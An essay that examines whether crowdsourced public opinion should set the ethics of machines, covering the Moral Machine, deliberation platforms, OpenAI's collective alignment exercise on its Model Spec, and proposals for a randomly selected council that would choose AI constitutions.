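Crowds look most useful when moral theories conflict, because a designer who can't tell whether a utilitarian or a Kantian is right might hope that many people together will be wiser than any one expert. Baum points out that saying crowds give better answers requires a standard of what is better. If the standard is the crowd's own opinion, the claim is circular. If it is anything else, the designer already has a moral view and is using the crowd as a tool.

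Baum and Slavkovik's *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* distinguishes social aggregation from moral aggregation, which deals with values and uncertainty. A vote at the elevator is social aggregation, so the designer learns how many people favour each action but not how to weigh privacy against safety or how unsure to be about the answer.

*Measuring Moral Acceptability in E-deliberation* (Verdiesen, Dignum and Van Den Hoven, 2018) distinguishes social acceptance from moral acceptability. A result is *socially accepted* if people go along with it, for example because a majority voted for it. It is *morally acceptable* if it meets moral standards that don't depend on the vote. People sometimes accept results that are morally unacceptable and reject results that are acceptable. The paper cites Colombia's 2016 peace referendum as a vote that went wrong for those most affected.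 By the paper's account, city dwellers, who had suffered much less from the guerrilla war, outvoted the rural population, which had suffered most.

The remedy that Verdiesen and her co-authors propose is an online platform for guided deliberation. It applies five conditions from the political scientist James Fishkin:

- Everyone gets accurate and relevant information.
- Participants compare positions by the evidence for them.
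- The discussion covers every major position the public holds.
- Participants weigh the arguments sincerely.
- A view counts according to its evidence, whoever puts it forward.

These conditions would improve the elevator survey, because participants would learn what the mail contained and hear from someone in a wheelchair before they answered. But Verdiesen and colleagues want the process to identify morally acceptable outcomes, and the conditions cannot guarantee that. A group could be well informed and sincere and still decide that the convenience of the many outweighs a serious burden on a few. The process can also end in a majority vote, which has the weakness Verdiesen and colleagues set out to correct.

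The natural reply is that nobody has a neutral way to measure moral acceptability. Someone who says the majority is wrong is offering one more opinion, and it isn't obvious why that opinion should outweigh the others.

I think this reply proves too much, because people who disagree about moral theory often agree on particular wrongs. A utilitarian and a Kantian would both object to a robot that made cleaners wait because the managers found them unsightly, and they could explain why without settling their dispute. The lack of an agreed theory doesn't make every majority verdict as good as any other. The reply is much stronger in contested cases, such as how long a parcel may delay a person. In those cases, a fair vote may be as good a guide as any, provided that all the options on the ballot are morally defensible.

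### When the majority ranks victims

The Moral Machine's visitors preferred to save young people and people of high status, but the German ethics commission's 2017 proposals ruled out distinctions based on personal features such as age. If the crowd's judgement decided what a machine does, the visitors' preference would override the commission's rule.

Support for favouring high-status victims largely disappears when people can ask for equal treatment, so a defender of crowds could blame the survey for that preference. But a better survey might still find a majority that wants to rank people. Suppose that after weeks of careful deliberation, 80 out of 100 people want cars to spare the young. The defender must then either program the cars that way or admit that something can override a well-informed majority.

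There is a strong case for overriding the majority when it favours people of higher social status. A car that spares executives over homeless people treats homeless people's lives as worth less, and they can't avoid this by staying off the road. Having had a vote doesn't answer their complaint, which is about how the car treats them.

Age is harder because everyone who lives long enough is first young and then old, so a rule that favours the young could treat people equally over their whole lives. A child also has more years to lose. But a 75-year-old who steps into the road today gets no benefit from a rule that didn't exist when she was ten. The German rule might be right about status but wrong about age, and counting how many people clicked on each drawing settles neither question.

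In Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, Edmond Awad and Sydney Levine criticise the commission's guidelines. The guidelines favour "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries" but also prohibit offsetting victims against one another, which Awad and Levine read as an attempt to combine two contradictory opinions.

The two can be reconciled in simple cases. Earlier braking lowers everyone's risk before anybody knows who will be in danger, whereas steering into one person to save two means choosing between identified victims. Reconciling them is harder when a program reduces total injuries but moves some of the risk from passengers to cyclists. The experts also left this question open, so an engineer would have to find the answer elsewhere.

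### Smaller roles for the crowd

Several weaker positions keep the public involved without letting every majority decide. The first row of this table gives the full argument for comparison.

| Position | Role of the crowd's judgement | If a majority wants cars to spare the young |
|---|---|---|
| The crowd decides | It determines what the machine does | Cars spare the young |
| The crowd advises | It informs policymakers, who decide | Policymakers may refuse, but must be ready to explain why |
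| Behaviour varies by community | It helps to shape local behaviour | Cars may behave differently in different places |
| The crowd chooses within the law | It settles what the law leaves open | It depends on whether the law forbids the distinction |

Awad and Levine defend the advisory position. Both worked on the Moral Machine, but they don't want engineers to program its results into cars. They call the role of crowdsourced ethics "modest yet valuable" and compare it to opinion polls and public comments on proposed regulations. Polls reach only people willing to answer and often don't reveal the reasons for their answers. Comment periods mostly attract people who are already engaged and can read technical language. An enjoyable website reaches many more people, and randomly varying its cases can show what influences their answers.

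Policymakers could use the results to break ties when experts disagree or to anticipate how people will react to a rule. If they rejected the public's view, they would at least know what they had to explain. Governments outside Europe could also use representative samples to check whether European guidelines suit their own citizens.

Using the crowd as a tiebreaker gives it more influence than it may seem, because the crowd would decide the hardest cases, where experts are most likely to be divided. The position also doesn't stop policymakers from citing public opinion only when it agrees with them and dismissing it as uninformed otherwise. They could reduce this risk by saying before the survey what kind of result would change their minds.

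The pluralist position starts from the fact that people hold different moral values. *Crowdsourcing a Moral Machine in a Pluralistic World* (2023) argues that people can understand a machine as acting morally only from within a particular moral perspective. It concludes that car makers should therefore program behaviour to depend on the context instead of applying one global standard. The differences between countries in the Moral Machine data would be a first input to more thorough methods, such as participatory technology assessment, in which members of the public help evaluate a technology.

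Letting each community set its own rules works better for courtesy than for crashes. A hospital and an office could reasonably give the same robot different elevator rules, and visitors would soon adapt. But people may fully understand why a community favours rich pedestrians without thinking that its cars should do so. A pedestrian's chance of survival would also change at the border. This kind of pluralism protects differences between communities, but if the local majority decides everything, it does not protect the minorities and visitors within each one.

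The third position is to let people choose only within limits set by law. Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, use the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard and soft ethics. *Hard ethics* consists of the non-negotiable constraints of law, regulation and safety. *Soft ethics* covers the remaining choices, where several actions may be defensible. In their example, a drone that monitors the environment must always obey aviation rules, but the people affected may reasonably disagree about how to weigh good data against privacy and the disturbance of wildlife.

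The researchers want machines to negotiate these trade-offs while they are running, because preferences change with people and circumstances. Designers would specify how the system collects and updates preferences, detects conflicts and enforces legal limits, but would not fix the preferences in advance. In the elevator example, the law might forbid the robot to disadvantage disabled people, and the building's users could decide how long it may delay everyone else to deliver urgent mail.

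Of the three positions, this one seems the best fit for everyday robots. People who lose a vote keep their legal protection, and a majority can't rank victims by status if the law forbids it. But laws can be unjust or years behind the technology, and they may not cover the case at hand. Negotiation also favours those represented in it. The robot's owner can set preferences in advance, while a passer-by may not know that a negotiation is taking place. Autili and colleagues set out a research agenda, so no results yet show how a machine would handle this.

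### The charge of token participation

*Token participation* means asking people for their views when their answers can't change the decision, or can change it only if the organiser already agrees. It lets an organisation claim public support without giving up any power.

AI companies have an interest in letting the public help decide how AI behaves. In a talk published as OpenAI's *Collective Alignment* (2024), product manager Teddy Lee explained why the company might want to share decisions about AI. He said nobody should trust a small group always to choose well for the rest of humanity. He also listed benefits to the company, including greater trust in its models, a lower risk of severe regulation and better sales in local markets. A company could get much of the benefit in trust and regulation from a process that only looked democratic.

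Lee used a distinction between four meanings of "democratising AI": wider use, wider participation in development, a wider distribution of profits, and shared governance, which is influence over decisions. A free version of a chatbot widens its use, but users have no share in governance if the company alone can withdraw that version. Public consultations can be tested in the same way, by asking which decisions would have turned out differently and who could have prevented that.

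Critics doubt OpenAI's commitment to shared governance. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* notes that the company's chief executive wants democratic processes, not just AI labs, to shape decisions about AI, but finds it unclear how this would work while AI labs spend millions on political lobbying. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, compares the company's policy proposals, which include "mechanisms for public input", with a California bill that contained similar safeguards, such as audits and incident reports. OpenAI had lobbied the governor to veto that bill.

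Salvaggio admits that OpenAI may have objected to state regulation or to the details of the bill. Lobbying is evidence about a company's motives, but even an insincere company could run a consultation that changed something. The best way to judge the charge is to look at how a particular consultation reached its decisions.

### Who decided in OpenAI's exercise

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. After pilot studies with around 1,000 people, which OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions, the company ran a further exercise and described it in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025). It had these steps:

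1. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries. They had to be able to read English, and about a third lived in the United States.
2. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive topics. For each prompt, they ranked four possible responses and explained their ranking.
3. An AI model ranked the same responses according to the existing Model Spec. People agreed with it about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in areas such as political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories.
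4. Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the document.
5. OpenAI's internal review adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility.

OpenAI therefore made the final decision. Participants never voted on the wording of a change, and the company says it didn't check the final proposals with them. Changes to rules higher in the document's hierarchy were also less likely to succeed, so the public had the least influence over the rules that users can't override.

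The 80% agreement is weaker support for the Model Spec than it sounds. OpenAI chose the prompts, and the model that did the ranking had already been trained on data about human preferences. Its rankings may have matched people's partly because of that training rather than because of the Model Spec.

OpenAI had a reasonable argument for an internal review. People who judge one conversation at a time may not see that a permissive rule would allow political manipulation on a large scale. This justifies giving someone the power to reject a popular proposal, but it doesn't show that the company whose product is at issue should hold that power. OpenAI approved every change itself, although it opens its announcement by saying that "no single person or institution" should define ideal behaviour for everyone.

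Even so, calling the exercise "token" seems too harsh, because the company published the data, changed some of its rules and listed legitimacy among the exercise's limitations. The exercise was not democratic control, but it fits the advisory position, in which the public informs a decision that others make.

Later work has not shifted that power. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published the roughly 15,000 criteria that the original participants had used to judge responses. A follow-up study with 982 people, 297 of them new, tested whether scores based on these criteria could predict which response people would prefer. The scores did so a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The study tested a measuring method, and participants didn't vote on the Model Spec.

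The researchers also made a shorter version with up to four compatible criteria per prompt. In the full version, a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal has one criterion against moral commentary and another in favour of pointing out drawbacks for women. The criteria in the short version are a neutral tone and a mention of gender equality. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

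OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose changes to the document and that various internal teams approve the final version. On 29 October 2026, the company reorganised it around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI writes the document and sets the limits within which developers and users can direct the model. The company invited the public to comment on the values, but it doesn't seem to have repeated the 2025 exercise before choosing them.

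Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes moving part of the decision outside AI companies. A council of 100 randomly selected Americans would get three months of training and then choose three constitutions for AI models. Companies that wanted federal contracts would have to train models on one of the three. The council would choose from documents by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had collected at least 100,000 signatures, and couldn't write a constitution itself.

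Such a council would have real power, because a company could ignore its choice only by giving up government business. Baum's question about standing would still apply. If the selection were purely random, a group making up 2% of the population would have about a 13% chance of having no member on the council.
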